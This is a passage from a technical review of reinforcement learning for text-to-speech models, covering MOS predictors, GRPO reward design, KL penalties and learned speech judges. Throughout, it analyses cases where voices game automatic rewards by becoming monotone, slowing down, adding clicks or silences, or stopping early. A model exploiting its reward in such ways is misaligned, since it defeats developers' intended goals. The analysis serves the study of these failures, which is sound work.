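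That assumption suits faults that run through a recording, such as a constant buzz, but a short fault barely lowers the average. If 190 frames score 4.2 and ten frames of a wrongly stressed word score 2.0, the recording still gets 4.09.

The team then added the predicted rating to the ordinary training loss:

rating loss = |5 − predicted MOS|

total loss = (λ × ordinary loss + rating loss) / (λ + 1)

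The ordinary loss mainly measures how far the generated spectrogram is from a target spectrogram of the same sentence. In the run with the least data, λ started at 90 because the predictor had been trained only on speech from finished systems and could not accurately rate the output of a half-trained one. λ then fell to 20, which still gave the rating loss less than 5% of the weight, so the speech model had little freedom to exploit the predictor's errors.

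Twenty listeners rated 25 recordings from each voice.

| Voice | Training speech | Rating without the predictor | Rating with it | Phone errors without | Phone errors with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 hours | 2.71 | 3.75 | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| FastSpeech | 18 hours | 3.40 | 3.78 | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Transformer | 18 hours | 4.06 | 4.01 | 14.5% | 14.5% |

The two weaker voices improved clearly, but the strongest did not change significantly. Choi and colleagues point out that the strongest voice often read long sentences well until the end and then became unintelligible, and that one score for the whole sentence does not show where the problem is. The strongest voice also had little room to improve, since human recordings passed through the same final processing step scored only 4.09.

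### Good at ranking systems, poor at ranking sentences

In *SOMOS*, Maniati, Vioni and colleagues (2022) tested predictors on speech whose faults are mostly prosodic. They generated 20,000 recordings with 200 TTS systems. All the systems used the same voice and the same program to produce the final waveform, so they differed mainly in stress, rhythm, pauses and intonation. Listeners gave about 359,000 ratings, and the team measured how well three predictors, two of which are shown here, correlated with those ratings.

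| Predictor | Training data | Correlation across systems | Correlation for single recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSNet | Voice conversion, 2018 | −0.39 | −0.08 |
| SSL-MOS | Older TTS and voice conversion | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| SSL-MOS | SOMOS | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Choi's predictor is an extended version of MOSNet, trained on the same 2018 ratings. MOSNet's negative correlation suggests that such a predictor is of little use once the remaining faults are prosodic. This is consistent with the improvement Choi's listeners heard, because the weak voices in that experiment had severe faults.

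The 0.98 is inflated because the test included systems from the training data and close variants of them. When Maniati and colleagues kept all 41 variants of one model out of the training data, the rank correlation of another predictor, LDNet, fell to 0.73 across systems and 0.31 for single recordings.

A reward has to score single recordings. If predicted and actual ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the predictor puts two recordings in the same order as listeners do is

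½ + arcsin(r) / π

That is about 94% for r = 0.98, 65% for 0.45, and 57% for 0.23, the last not much better than chance. A GRPO group is probably harder still, because its recordings all come from one model reading one text and are more alike than the recordings in SOMOS.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human ratings, which averages out when researchers compare whole systems. Random errors by the predictor also tend to cancel over thousands of training groups, so they mostly slow training down. Consistent errors are more dangerous because if a predictor scores even intonation slightly higher, every group pushes the voice toward it.

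*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, March 2025) advises reviewers to insist on the term "predicted MOS", because no listener gave the score. It also advises authors to choose a predictor trained on similar speech and to include human listeners unless there is a good reason not to. It cites the VoiceMOS Challenge 2023, which found that predictors may struggle with speech unlike their training data, such as another language, and that it is hard to know in advance how large a difference will cause problems. Reinforcement learning can add to this problem by moving the voice further from the predictor's training data.

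Human ratings have limits too. Cooper and colleagues warn that ordinary MOS tests on isolated sentences no longer distinguish well between good systems, and that ratings from different tests can't be compared.

*Voxtral TTS* (2026) compares two commercial models from ElevenLabs. On the Seed-TTS test set, Flash v2.5 had a higher predicted MOS than v3 (4.09 against 3.92) and a lower word error rate (0.86% against 1.26%). Listeners still preferred v3, particularly when the task was to convey an emotion. The comparison covers finished products and is not direct evidence about training, but a reward with the same bias would push a model toward less expressive speech.

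### Adding a predictor to other scores

Developers now usually combine predicted MOS with other rewards. Inworld AI (2025), in *TTS-1 Technical Report*, tuned its TTS-1 model with GRPO and three equally weighted terms:

reward = exp(−2.5 × WER) + (similarity + 1) / 2 + (DNSMOS − 1) / 4

The terms have equal weights, but they don't influence the combined score equally. For a nearly perfect recording, a rise of one percentage point in WER lowers the score by about 0.025, as much as a drop of 0.05 in similarity or 0.1 in DNSMOS. One wrong word in a 20-word sentence lowers it by 0.12, and DNSMOS would have to rise by almost half a point to make up for that. DNSMOS therefore matters most when all candidates have the right words.

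Inworld does not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which should limit how much training amplifies the predictor's noise.

Inworld also trained three versions on one reward each, and each version improved on its own score. The published curves don't show each version's other two scores, so it is unclear whether training on DNSMOS alone damaged the words or the voice. Training on the combined reward improved all three scores. In a separate test on English text, TTS-1 had a WER of 7.9% before tuning and 6.3% after.

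About 20 people also compared Inworld's two models with three commercial rivals in a blind test. The larger model, TTS-1-Max, won 97 of its 165 comparisons. But the test left out the versions from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the reward made either voice more pleasant.

*FlowTTS-GRPO* reports that training on a single reward often harmed other measures, but gives no figures for the harm. The paper combines rewards for DNSMOS, speech recognition and speaker similarity, dividing each by its standard deviation in the batch and then giving DNSMOS a weight of 0.4 and the others 1.0. With a weight of 0.2, the DNSMOS score hardly moved from its starting level, while a weight of 1.0 made it rise faster but slowed the gains in speaker similarity.

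In CosyVoice 3, the reward raised DNSMOS on the Chinese test from 3.35 to 3.54. A second version of DNSMOS, which was not used in training, rose from 3.89 to 3.99. Ten native speakers per language compared 30 samples and also preferred the tuned voices in both Chinese and English.

The training probably couldn't have made CosyVoice 3 much more monotone, because it changed only the part that turns speech tokens into a spectrogram and left the language model that generates the tokens fixed. A quality predictor may be a fairly safe reward for a component that mainly controls acoustic detail.

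These experiments do not show predicted MOS rising while human ratings fall. To test for that, a developer could train a voice on predicted MOS alone and have listeners rate it at regular intervals. Inworld's DNSMOS-only version comes close to this test, but the Inworld report gives no listener ratings for it.

### DMOSpeech: separating distillation from the scores

In a controlled comparison, speaker-similarity scores rose while listeners' naturalness ratings fell. In *DMOSpeech*, Li, Kumar and Jin (2024) started with a "teacher" diffusion model, which turns random noise into speech by removing the noise in 128 small steps. They then trained a "student" model to match the teacher's output in four steps, a process called distillation.

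The shorter process also makes it practical to pass gradients from a scoring model back through the whole student. Two losses use this:

recogniser loss = −log P(text | speech)

speaker loss = 1 − similarity to the reference voice

Only the student trains on these scores. A fixed rule sets each recording's length from the number of phones and the reference speaker's pace.

Listeners rated naturalness and voice similarity from 1 to 5.

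| Version | WER | Similarity score | Naturalness | Rated voice similarity | Pitch variation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9.51% | 0.55 | 4.22 | 4.03 | 0.70 |
| Distillation only | 5.67% | 0.53 | 4.19 | 3.69 | 0.61 |
| Recogniser loss added | 1.79% | 0.55 | 4.25 | 3.73 | 0.57 |
| Speaker loss added | 6.62% | 0.70 | 4.07 | 4.35 | 0.61 |
| Both losses added | 1.94% | 0.69 | 4.27 | 4.35 | 0.58 |

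Adding only the speaker loss to distillation raised the similarity score from 0.53 to 0.70, but naturalness fell from 4.19 to 4.07 and the error rate rose. Listeners agreed that the voice was closer to the reference, so the score reflected a real gain in similarity, but it doesn't measure naturalness or errors. Adding the recogniser loss as well restored naturalness.

Listeners rated the final model's voice as closer to the reference clip than the same speaker's other recordings (4.35 against 3.51). People sound different from one recording to the next, and a similarity target penalizes that variation. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* describes a related trade-off that doesn't involve a reward, in which less random sampling can improve speaker similarity but make speech less expressive.

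To measure pitch variation, Li, Kumar and Jin generated 50 readings of the same text with the same reference, and repeated this for 40 speakers. They calculated the coefficient of variation of pitch (F0), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and averaged it over the frames. This measures how much repeated readings differ. A voice that read a sentence with the same lively melody every time would score zero, so a low value does not mean the voice is monotone.

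The measure may also reflect timing. Values near 0.7 are surprisingly high for pitch alone, possibly because frames without pitch count as zero. Suppose 35 of the 50 readings have a pitch of 200 Hz at some moment and the other 15 are silent. The mean is then 140 Hz, the standard deviation is about 92 Hz, and the variation is 0.65, even though every voiced reading has the same pitch.

With that caution, the table allows a rough separation of causes. Distillation lowered the variation from 0.70 to 0.61, about three-quarters of the total drop, and the two losses together lowered it further to 0.58. The rest of the drop seems to come from the recogniser loss, since the speaker loss alone left the value at 0.61. That fits the flattening seen with recognition rewards elsewhere, but a difference of 0.03 without error margins is weak evidence.

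Li, Kumar and Jin argue that less variation can be an advantage. About a tenth of the teacher's recordings broke off at the end because of badly cut training data, and distillation made this fault much rarer. They also compared the distributions of pitch in the student's and the teacher's speech. The distance between them was 16.53 when both models read one text repeatedly, but only 2.55 across different texts and references. So the student kept the teacher's overall pitch range and mainly lost variety between readings of the same sentence.

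### DMOSpeech 2: training only the length

In *DMOSpeech 2*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) again trained a four-step student with the recogniser and speaker losses, but used another diffusion-type model, F5-TTS, as the teacher. They also replaced the fixed length rule with a small network that gives a probability to each possible length up to 30 seconds, in 0.1-second steps.

GRPO then trains this network while the speech generator stays fixed. For each text and reference, the network draws 16 lengths, the student produces a recording of each length, and two scoring models supply the reward:

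reward = log P(text | speech) + 3 × similarity

The team skipped any batch whose best and worst rewards differed by less than 0.01, so that the model wouldn't learn from meaningless differences. They also used a KL penalty with β = 0.04.

This setup limits the forms reward hacking could take, because the network chooses only one number per recording. It can make speech slower or faster but can't directly learn a flat melody or a click. It could still raise its score by slowing speech down, as with other recognition rewards.

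In a comparative test, listeners preferred the student with the trained length network over the same student with the untrained one. On naturalness, the average preference was 0.43 in English and 0.26 in Chinese, with each vote counted as −1, 0 or +1.

The preprint, *DMOSpeech 2* (2025), puts this gain in perspective with WERs for several ways of choosing the length on the English test:

| Source of the length | WER | Similarity score |
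|---|---|---|
| Network before GRPO | 3.75% | 0.672 |
| Rule based on speaking rate | 2.03% | 0.682 |
| Length of the human recording | 1.82% | 0.697 |
| Network after GRPO | 1.75% | 0.698 |

Before GRPO, the network was worse than the simple rule, so part of the improvement came from fixing a poor component. After GRPO, its lengths gave slightly fewer errors than the human lengths. The paper does not publish the lengths, so it is unclear whether the trained network slowed the speech down.

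With groups of eight, error rates and similarity both got much worse after about 2,000 steps, so the team stopped at 1,500 and used groups of 16. The preprint attributes the deterioration to overfitting to the reward. That could be right, because the reward came from two small scoring models and the evaluation used different ones, so the reward could have kept rising while the evaluation results got worse. But unless the team also published the training reward, readers can't distinguish overfitting from unstable training.

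### Letting the teacher take the first steps

The student's readings of the same sentence again varied less than the teacher's. To restore the variety, Li and colleagues used the teacher to start generating each recording and the student to finish it. In their main setup, the teacher runs for 14 early steps and the student for the last two.

The order matters because a diffusion model sets the timing, pauses and pitch contour in the early steps, while the signal is still mostly noise, and refines the sound and the speaker's identity in the later ones. The teacher can therefore vary how the sentence is spoken, while the student still supplies the voice quality it learned from the scores.

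The team measured pitch variation across 50 readings of each of 20 texts, this time giving all readings of a text the same total length.

| Version | Pitch variation between readings | English WER | Similarity score | Seconds to generate one second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.666 | 1.95% | 0.662 | 0.167 |
| Student | 0.464 | 1.75% | 0.698 | 0.032 |
| Teacher, then student | 0.593 | 1.74% | 0.699 | 0.094 |

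The student lost 30% of the teacher's variation. The combination reached 89% of the teacher's value, recovering a little under two-thirds of the loss. Accuracy and similarity did not fall, so the student's good scores did not depend on its narrow range of readings. The combination takes about three times as long as the student alone and requires storing both models.

Chinese listeners preferred the combination to the student by 0.45 for naturalness and 0.30 for similarity, but in English the differences were close to zero. A listener who hears one reading of each sentence can't tell how much another reading would differ, so this kind of test detects restored variety poorly. The Chinese gain suggests that the individual readings also improved, though the paper does not explain why only one language benefited.

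Li and colleagues attribute the lost variation to distillation. The earlier DMOSpeech results make that likely, but DMOSpeech 2 has no version trained by distillation alone, so the recogniser and speaker losses could also have contributed to its 30% drop in variation. The length training can't be responsible, because the pitch test used fixed lengths.

The team also compared UTMOS's predicted ratings for the teacher, the student and the combination. After they removed the differences in average score, the ratings had similar distributions, even though the three differed greatly in pitch variation. A predictor that rates one recording at a time cannot detect that a voice reads nearly the same way every time.

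## Why the scores did not register the damage

In most of the documented cases, the score was accurate, but the damage was to qualities of the speech that it did not measure. The Korean call-centre voice made fewer errors, and DMOSpeech's speaker loss brought the voice closer to its reference.

| Voice or method | Score rewarded | What the model did | What the reward left out | How the team noticed |
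|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean call-centre voice | Character errors, likelihood | Became monotone | Pitch movement | Listeners' votes, pitch plot |
| Same voice, similarity added | Errors, likelihood, speaker similarity | Often failed to stop | Unclear, since errors still counted | Error rate of 42.63% |
| Drama role-play voice | Character errors | Became flatter | Fit with the scene | Trained annotators |
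| Seed-TTS | Word errors, similarity | Slowed down | Pace | Developers' own observation |
| Cantonese voice for older people | Recogniser, model of professional speech | Added long silences | A limit on length | Recording lengths, listeners' ratings |
| GOAT | Starting model's token probabilities | Broke off early | Whether the text was finished | Sudden drop in token counts |
| Emotional CosyVoice 2 | Emotion recogniser | Added clicks and harsh consonants | Naturalness, pronunciation | Listening |
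| DMOSpeech, speaker loss only | Similarity | Lost some naturalness and accuracy | Naturalness, words | Ratings, error rate |
| DMOSpeech students | Word accuracy, similarity | Read each sentence more uniformly | Variety between readings | Pitch across 50 readings |
| Speech editor | Likelihood, with error and length checks | Nothing bad; the team warned of silence and repetition | The words, if likelihood stood alone | Reasoning in advance |

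Only the Korean voice that failed to stop did something its reward should have penalized heavily. People found the other failures by listening or by calculating a second measure. Shin and colleagues, for instance, asked listeners which recording sounded more natural in pitch and flow, which their reward did not measure.

### A property can change without changing the score

Flat and lively readings with the same transcript get the same error rate, and a more accurate recogniser would not change that. This is why the scores did not register the monotone Korean voice, the flat role-play voice or the slow speech from Seed-TTS. Similarly, the similarity score did not register the wrong words from the DMOSpeech voice trained only for similarity, because a voice can match its reference while getting words wrong.

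Leaving a property out does not always make it worse. Schuhmann (2026), in *The Voice-Acting Actor*, describes a TTS model from the non-profit LAION that performs lines from written stage directions. The system makes eight takes of each line and keeps the one with the best combined score for genuineness, blending of vocal sounds, match with the requested delivery, and correct words. No term checks whether a requested scream or sigh is there. The chosen take contained the sound 15.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% for a random take and 37.9% for a perfect choice. The omission wasted most of the possible gain but did no harm. (An automatic detector counted the sounds. LAION has not completed a listening study.)

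Training flattens a voice systematically only if flat readings score slightly higher than expressive ones, for example because they are easier to transcribe. One fix is to reward the missing property directly, as EmphTTS (Li et al.) does by adding a reward for emphasis to GRPO.

### A learned scorer can be wrong about unfamiliar sounds

The clicks in the emotional voice have a different cause. The reward did measure emotion, but the recogniser gave high scores to sounds that listeners found unnatural. A better recogniser could have prevented them. The long silences of the Cantonese voice probably have a similar cause, since its expert model seems to have favoured exaggerated slowness.

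LAION produced an extreme example without any training, by altering the voice-acting model's internal activity while it was speaking, pushing it in a direction associated with high quality. At a strong setting, the output was no longer speech. Its word error rate was 103%, and its length was off by almost 14 seconds, yet both of the quality scores that LAION used were 1.000, the maximum.

The scorers were roughly right, with raw scores of only 1.31 out of 6 and 1.97 out of 10. The error came from converting those scores into percentiles. The team had fitted the conversion on speech, and for this audio it gave percentiles at the top of the range. The word error rate and the recording length revealed the mistake.

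Schuhmann reports that the speech recogniser Whisper produces fluent text for audio that is no longer speech, so a readable transcript does not prove that a person could understand the recording.

### Fluent speech can have the wrong words

A fluency or quality score may be computed without the text, in which case it can't check whether the words are right. The LAION team saw this effect when it stacked adapters, small sets of added weights that each change some aspect of the voice. With seven adapters active, the word error rate rose from 6.3% to 49.6%, but genuineness fell only from 4.16 to 4.04 out of 6, and the blending score rose from 6.59 to 7.17 out of 10. The test used only 16 prompts and one order of adapters, but the gap is large. If a developer trained a model on those two scores alone, the reward would not penalize wrong words.

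GOAT is a partial example. Its reward depends on the text, because the starting model uses the text to predict tokens, but nothing checks that the recording reaches the end of the sentence.

Ren and colleagues warned about silence and repetition in their speech editor, which would have the same cause. Their likelihood reward also receives the text, but averaging over tokens can hide the editor's failure to speak that text. The closest documented training failure is the conversational model that often stayed silent when its developers rewarded only audio quality.

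### A score for one recording cannot measure variety

Suppose a model can read a sentence aloud in ten good ways, each of which scores 0.95. Its average reward is 0.95 whether it uses all ten or repeats the same one every time. If one reading scores 0.951, the average is highest when the model uses only that one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general argument that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a single output, and that a KL penalty only pushes back against this. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability of that outcome, so that common outcomes receive less reward. A model trained this way should produce outcomes in proportion to their original rewards, which would keep all ten readings almost equally common.

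The DMOSpeech student models are the clearest example of lost variety in speech. Distillation probably caused most of the loss, but the scores used in training did not reward restoring it. Alibaba's diversity reward is an exception among the rewards in these studies, because Gao and colleagues compare each recording with the others in its group.

### How far a KL penalty lets the model move

The trainer can limit all four problems by keeping the model close to its starting point. How much this helps follows from the objective:

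objective = sum of p(y) × r(y) − β × sum of p(y) × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here y is a possible recording, r is its reward, and p₀ and p are its old and new probabilities. The new probabilities must add up to 1, which introduces a constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β × (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since λ and β are the same for every recording, solving for p(y) gives

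new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. The result has long been known outside machine learning, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that statistical physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

Suppose the starting model gives a lively reading 80% of the time and a flat one 20%. The lively reading scores 0.93 and the flat one 0.98. The odds of a flat reading start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by exp(0.05 / β).

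| β | Odds multiply by | Share of flat readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 0.04 | 3.49 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | Almost 100% |

Speech teams have used all four values of β. Their rewards differ, so the table doesn't predict the shares they would see, but it shows how sensitive the shares are to β.

If both readings earned the same reward, their shares would stay at 80% and 20%. At this optimum, the voice therefore becomes flatter when the score slightly favors flat speech, not when it merely ignores liveliness.

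The result also depends on how likely the starting model was to produce each reading. Suppose a reading full of clicks also earns 0.98, but the starting model produces it once in a million recordings. If the only alternative is the lively reading, the clicking one's share at β = 0.01 is still only about one in 6,700. A KL penalty therefore protects better against strange sounds than against flat speech, which the starting model already produces fairly often.

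*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every output's probability above zero if it started above zero, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. But that probability can still be too small to matter to a listener. At β = 0.01, about one recording in 38 would be lively, and at β = 0.001 nobody would ever hear one.

The formula also assumes that the model can represent the best distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it cannot, a small β may push training towards a few safe outputs, even if the ideal solution would keep all valid outputs in their original proportions. This prediction is theoretical, but it suggests that a weak penalty can reduce variety more than the formula implies.

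### How GRPO enlarges tiny differences

Take GRPO's usual advantage formula, and suppose that two of eight recordings are flat and each scores g more than the other six. The mean lies g/4 above the lower score, and the standard deviation is 0.433g. The advantage of each flat recording is then

0.75g / 0.433g = +1.73

and that of each of the others is −0.58. The gap g cancels out, so a lead of 0.0005 counts as much as a lead of 0.05. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only when the spread is about as small.)

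Dividing rewards by a standard deviation σ also weakens the KL penalty, because it changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by σ. LAION also tuned its voice-acting model with GRPO, and in one run the average σ was about 0.1. At that value, β = 0.1 would act like 0.01, and the flat reading in the example would end up at 97% instead of 29%. These percentages describe the end point of training, which a short run may never reach, so the short run by Liu and colleagues may have protected their voice more than their β of 0.1 did.

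The closest documented parallel is in image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reward models gave similar images almost identical scores, and the division then turned the small differences into large advantages. They call this an "illusory advantage". Under one reward model the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark, and under another the colours became oversaturated. Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. But a win rate also discards the size of a gap, so an image that narrowly wins every comparison gets the maximum reward. The remedy can only work if the comparison model judges close pairs more reliably than the original scorer does.

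Several studies of language models have compared training with and without the division. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing it improved both quality and diversity when the rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. Recogniser rewards late in speech training probably resemble the noisy case. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the squared error that noise causes in the update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the standard deviation falls tenfold and nothing else changes, the bound rises a hundredfold.

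Dividing by the standard deviation can also introduce a consistent bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this division made models overconfident when predicting chance events, and that removing it restored calibration. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained forecasting models with two scoring rules, changing only whether the division was used. With it, the stated probabilities became steadily worse and too extreme, although the models picked the right outcome about as often. These experiments measured stated probabilities, not the variety of spoken readings, so they make a loss of variety in speech more plausible but don't demonstrate it.

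Large penalties also have limited use. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that the advantage of a single bad answer in a group of K cannot fall below −(K − 1)/√K. For eight recordings the limit is about −2.5, or −2.6 with the standard deviation used above. Giving an endless recording a reward of −100 instead of −1 therefore lowers its advantage very little. But it widens the spread of rewards so much that the other seven recordings get almost the same advantage, whether their speech is flat or lively.

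*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the treatment of the standard deviation changes the objective, while subtracting the group mean does not. Developers can skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Inworld did for TTS-1. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also suggests dropping prompts whose rewards barely differ, much as DMOSpeech 2 did. None of the speech studies here trained the same voice with and without the division, so how much it contributes to the flattening is unknown.

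### What research on overoptimisation adds

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising a proxy reward lowers the true one. Its main reference point is a 2023 experiment on language models, in which Leo Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. Early on, doubling the gain would thus take four times the divergence.

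*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models led to higher gold scores in that experiment, while the size of the trained model mattered little across the two sizes tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less. The Cantonese voice partly fits this pattern, because retraining its expert model brought the recordings back to their normal length.

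These findings apply best to scorers that imitate human judgement, such as emotion recognisers and models that predict listener ratings. They apply less to transcript rewards, because even a perfect speech recogniser outputs only the words.

Speech also lacks a curve like the one from 2023. No team in the table published listener ratings from several points in a single run trained on automatic scores.

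### Could poor tuning explain the failures?

Too high a learning rate, too weak a KL penalty or too many steps could also ruin a voice. Shin and colleagues report no KL weight, learning rate or group size, and they did not train a second GRPO voice with more conservative settings, so their experiment cannot rule out poor tuning as the cause.

How the reward changes during training helps to tell the two explanations apart. If it rises while the speech gets worse, the reward favours the wrong thing or omits something important. If the reward falls too, training has broken down. The Korean voice that failed to stop looks like a breakdown, as does Gao and colleagues' longer GRPO run, which got worse on the measure it was supposed to improve, despite a β of 0.1.

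Two of LAION's five GRPO runs also ended with a lower reward than they started with. In one of them, the reward fell from 0.409 to 0.347 because the prompts used a format that was absent from the model's training. Comparing rewards only works if they are calculated in the same way. In a later run, the emotion term looked 70% better than before, largely because the team had started giving partial credit and requesting easier emotions. On the unchanged test, that model expressed the requested emotion less strongly than the model it started from.

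Some of LAION's failures did not involve a reward. The voice-acting model got stuck repeating "ha ha" when the team doubled the strength of its emotion adapters. When the team combined two adapters for vocal sounds at 1.5 times their normal strength, the output was babble in all five repeats, with a median word error rate of 82%. A single trial with just one of those adapters at the same strength produced no errors.

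The results of reward training also depended on the settings. A KL penalty kept the Japanese model's recordings near their normal length, and a gentler schedule stopped GOAT from cutting speech short. A similar transcript reward made CosyVoice 2 sound more natural after a short training run.

But changing the reward also made a large difference. Adding a style term to the role-play model's reward greatly improved its delivery, and removing the prosody judgement from another model's reward sharply lowered its emotion score. Wang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test with listeners. They used the same learning rate for all their emotional voices, and listeners still rated the voice trained with the more robust reward model as more natural. Even this test isn't fully controlled, because label smoothing may have helped simply by making the reward stop changing the model earlier.

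The reward and the tuning are therefore more compatible as explanations than they first appear. The KL formula divides the gap between two rewards by β, so halving the gap has the same effect as doubling β. A stronger penalty can keep the share of flat readings close to its original 20%, but no value of β can bring it below 20% while flat readings receive a higher reward. Gentler settings might have prevented most of the damage to the Korean voice, but if flat speech did score higher, making the voice livelier than it was before training would have required a different reward.

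## Rewards built from human speech and human comparisons

Most of the scores behind these failures left out something that listeners notice, so several teams have collected human comparisons between recordings or examples of good human speech to supply it. Shin and colleagues used listeners' choices directly in DPO, but their 600 choices covered only one Korean voice. A learned reward model takes more work to build, but it can then score any number of new recordings.

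### A judge trained on 99,000 comparisons

For *SpeechJudge* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used six TTS models to produce 99,000 pairs of recordings. Both recordings in a pair used the same text, in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. Over two months, 69 annotators marked whether each recording had the right words and which one in each pair sounded more natural, with two or three people judging every pair. The team estimates the market price of this work at about $70,000, or 28 cents a judgement. At that rate, the 600 choices for the Korean voice would cost about $170.

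Excluding ties, two annotators picked the same recording only 69% of the time. Agreement was 74% on ordinary Chinese speech but 62% on ordinary English, probably because most annotators were native Mandarin speakers.

To compare automatic judges, the team selected 1,000 pairs on which all annotators had agreed.

| Judge | Agreed with listeners |
|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | 44.5% |
| UTMOS | 53.7% |
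| Word error rate | 57.9% |
| DNSMOS | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% |
| Score-only model trained on the comparisons | 72.7% |
| SpeechJudge | 77.2% |
| SpeechJudge, majority of ten votes | 79.4% |

Speaker similarity did worse than chance. In many pairs, a system had to speak Chinese in an English speaker's voice or the reverse, so a closer copy of the voice may also have had a stronger accent. The test slightly disadvantages WER, because Zhang and colleagues had removed pairs whose error rates differed by 12 percentage points or more. The test also contains only the clear cases, so SpeechJudge's 77.2% does not show that it beats the annotators' 69%.

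SpeechJudge starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an analysis of each of 42,000 training pairs. Its verdict matched the annotators' on 25,000 pairs, and SpeechJudge learned to imitate those analyses. On the other 17,000, SpeechJudge trained using a variant of GRPO that gave a reward of 1 for agreeing with the annotators and −1 for disagreeing.

The team then used the judge to tune a small TTS model that had not been used in the data collection. People checked the words and rated each tuned voice against the untuned one, on a scale where zero meant equally natural.

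| Training signal | Recordings with the right words | Naturalness against untuned voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0 |
| Existing preference pairs about intelligibility | 87% | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| SpeechJudge's human comparisons | 91% | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| The intelligibility pairs, relabelled by the judge | 91% | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| New recordings, scored by the judge during training | 90% | 0.25 ± 0.09 |

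The last method did best on naturalness, but training on pairs chosen for intelligibility achieved almost three-quarters of its gain, and the intervals overlap. Training on the naturalness judge clearly helped this model, but it is less clear that it makes speech more natural than training on the intelligibility pairs does.

Another test suggests why the gain was small. The team generated 100 recordings of each text with one model and had SpeechJudge pick the best. Listeners preferred its pick to a random recording in 43.0% of comparisons and the random one in 30.2%. Excluding ties, the pick won 59% of the time, a small advantage for the best of 100. Either the recordings were very similar or SpeechJudge ranked them unreliably. Either problem could also limit GRPO, which relies on the same sort of comparison between recordings from one model.

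Zhang and colleagues found that the judge can still give too much weight to cleanness when one recording is clean but robotic and the other is slightly noisy but lively. During training, that bias could steadily push a voice towards flat delivery. The team did not measure pitch in the tuned voices, so nobody knows whether that happened.

### Describing the pitch before giving a score

In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) tried to tie a judge's score more closely to prosody. The team, mostly at Meta, collected about 31,000 expert ratings of synthetic conversations. Raters scored expressiveness, intonation, pacing, pronunciation and the sounds between words, such as breaths and "uh", and then scored how human the speech sounded overall.

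To prepare the training examples, software located every vowel and measured its length, loudness and pitch, including how much the pitch moved and whether it rose or fell. GPT-4o turned the measurements into written notes on each utterance. It then received the human ratings and wrote an explanation that led to them. Finally, the team trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce the notes, the explanation and the scores from the audio alone.

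The finished judge therefore writes about pitch without running the measuring software, and its explanations imitate ones that GPT-4o wrote with access to the answer. In one published example, it rates expressive intensity 3, expressive correctness 4, intonation 4, fillers 5 and pacing 3, then gives an overall score of 2. The explanation makes the judge easier to inspect, but the overall score does not follow directly from it.

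Still, the pitch information helped. On conversations from a system absent from the training data, the judge's scores correlated at 0.465 with the average human rating. Without pitch in the training notes, the correlation fell by more than 0.12. The best UTMOSv2 variant reached 0.245.

Shen and colleagues compare the 0.465 with a correlation of 0.532 between two randomly chosen halves of the rating panel, which they treat as an upper limit. The real limit is higher. Both half-panels are noisy, whereas the judge is up against the average of the whole panel, which is less so. The usual correction for panel size is

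reliability of the whole panel = 2 × 0.532 / (1 + 0.532) = 0.69

A judge that matched the true average opinion exactly would correlate with the panel at about √0.69, or 0.83. GSRM is much better than the older predictors but still well short of 0.83.

The team used GSRM to tune a conversational speech model with GRPO, on 9,200 spoken prompts with four responses each. The reward was the plain average of the sub-scores, plus a score for simple, conversational wording. Five people then compared the tuned and untuned models on each of 50 new prompts.

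| Quality | Tuned model won | Untuned model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Pacing | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Intonation | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Overall naturalness | 82% | 12% | 6% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that training on a learned judge can improve intonation for human listeners. The team removed outlying ratings and took a majority vote on each prompt, and the overall figures are shares of prompts, so individual listeners agreed less than 82% suggests. Some replies may have won because their wording was simpler, which can also make a reply sound more human.

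The pronunciation score may create a loophole in the reward. Raters give a 1 for a mistake, a 2 for no mistake, and a 3 if they are not sure. The paper describes every sub-score in the reward as running from 1 to 5, but does not explain how it converted this one. If the original codes went into the average, a word too unclear to judge would have scored higher than a correct one.

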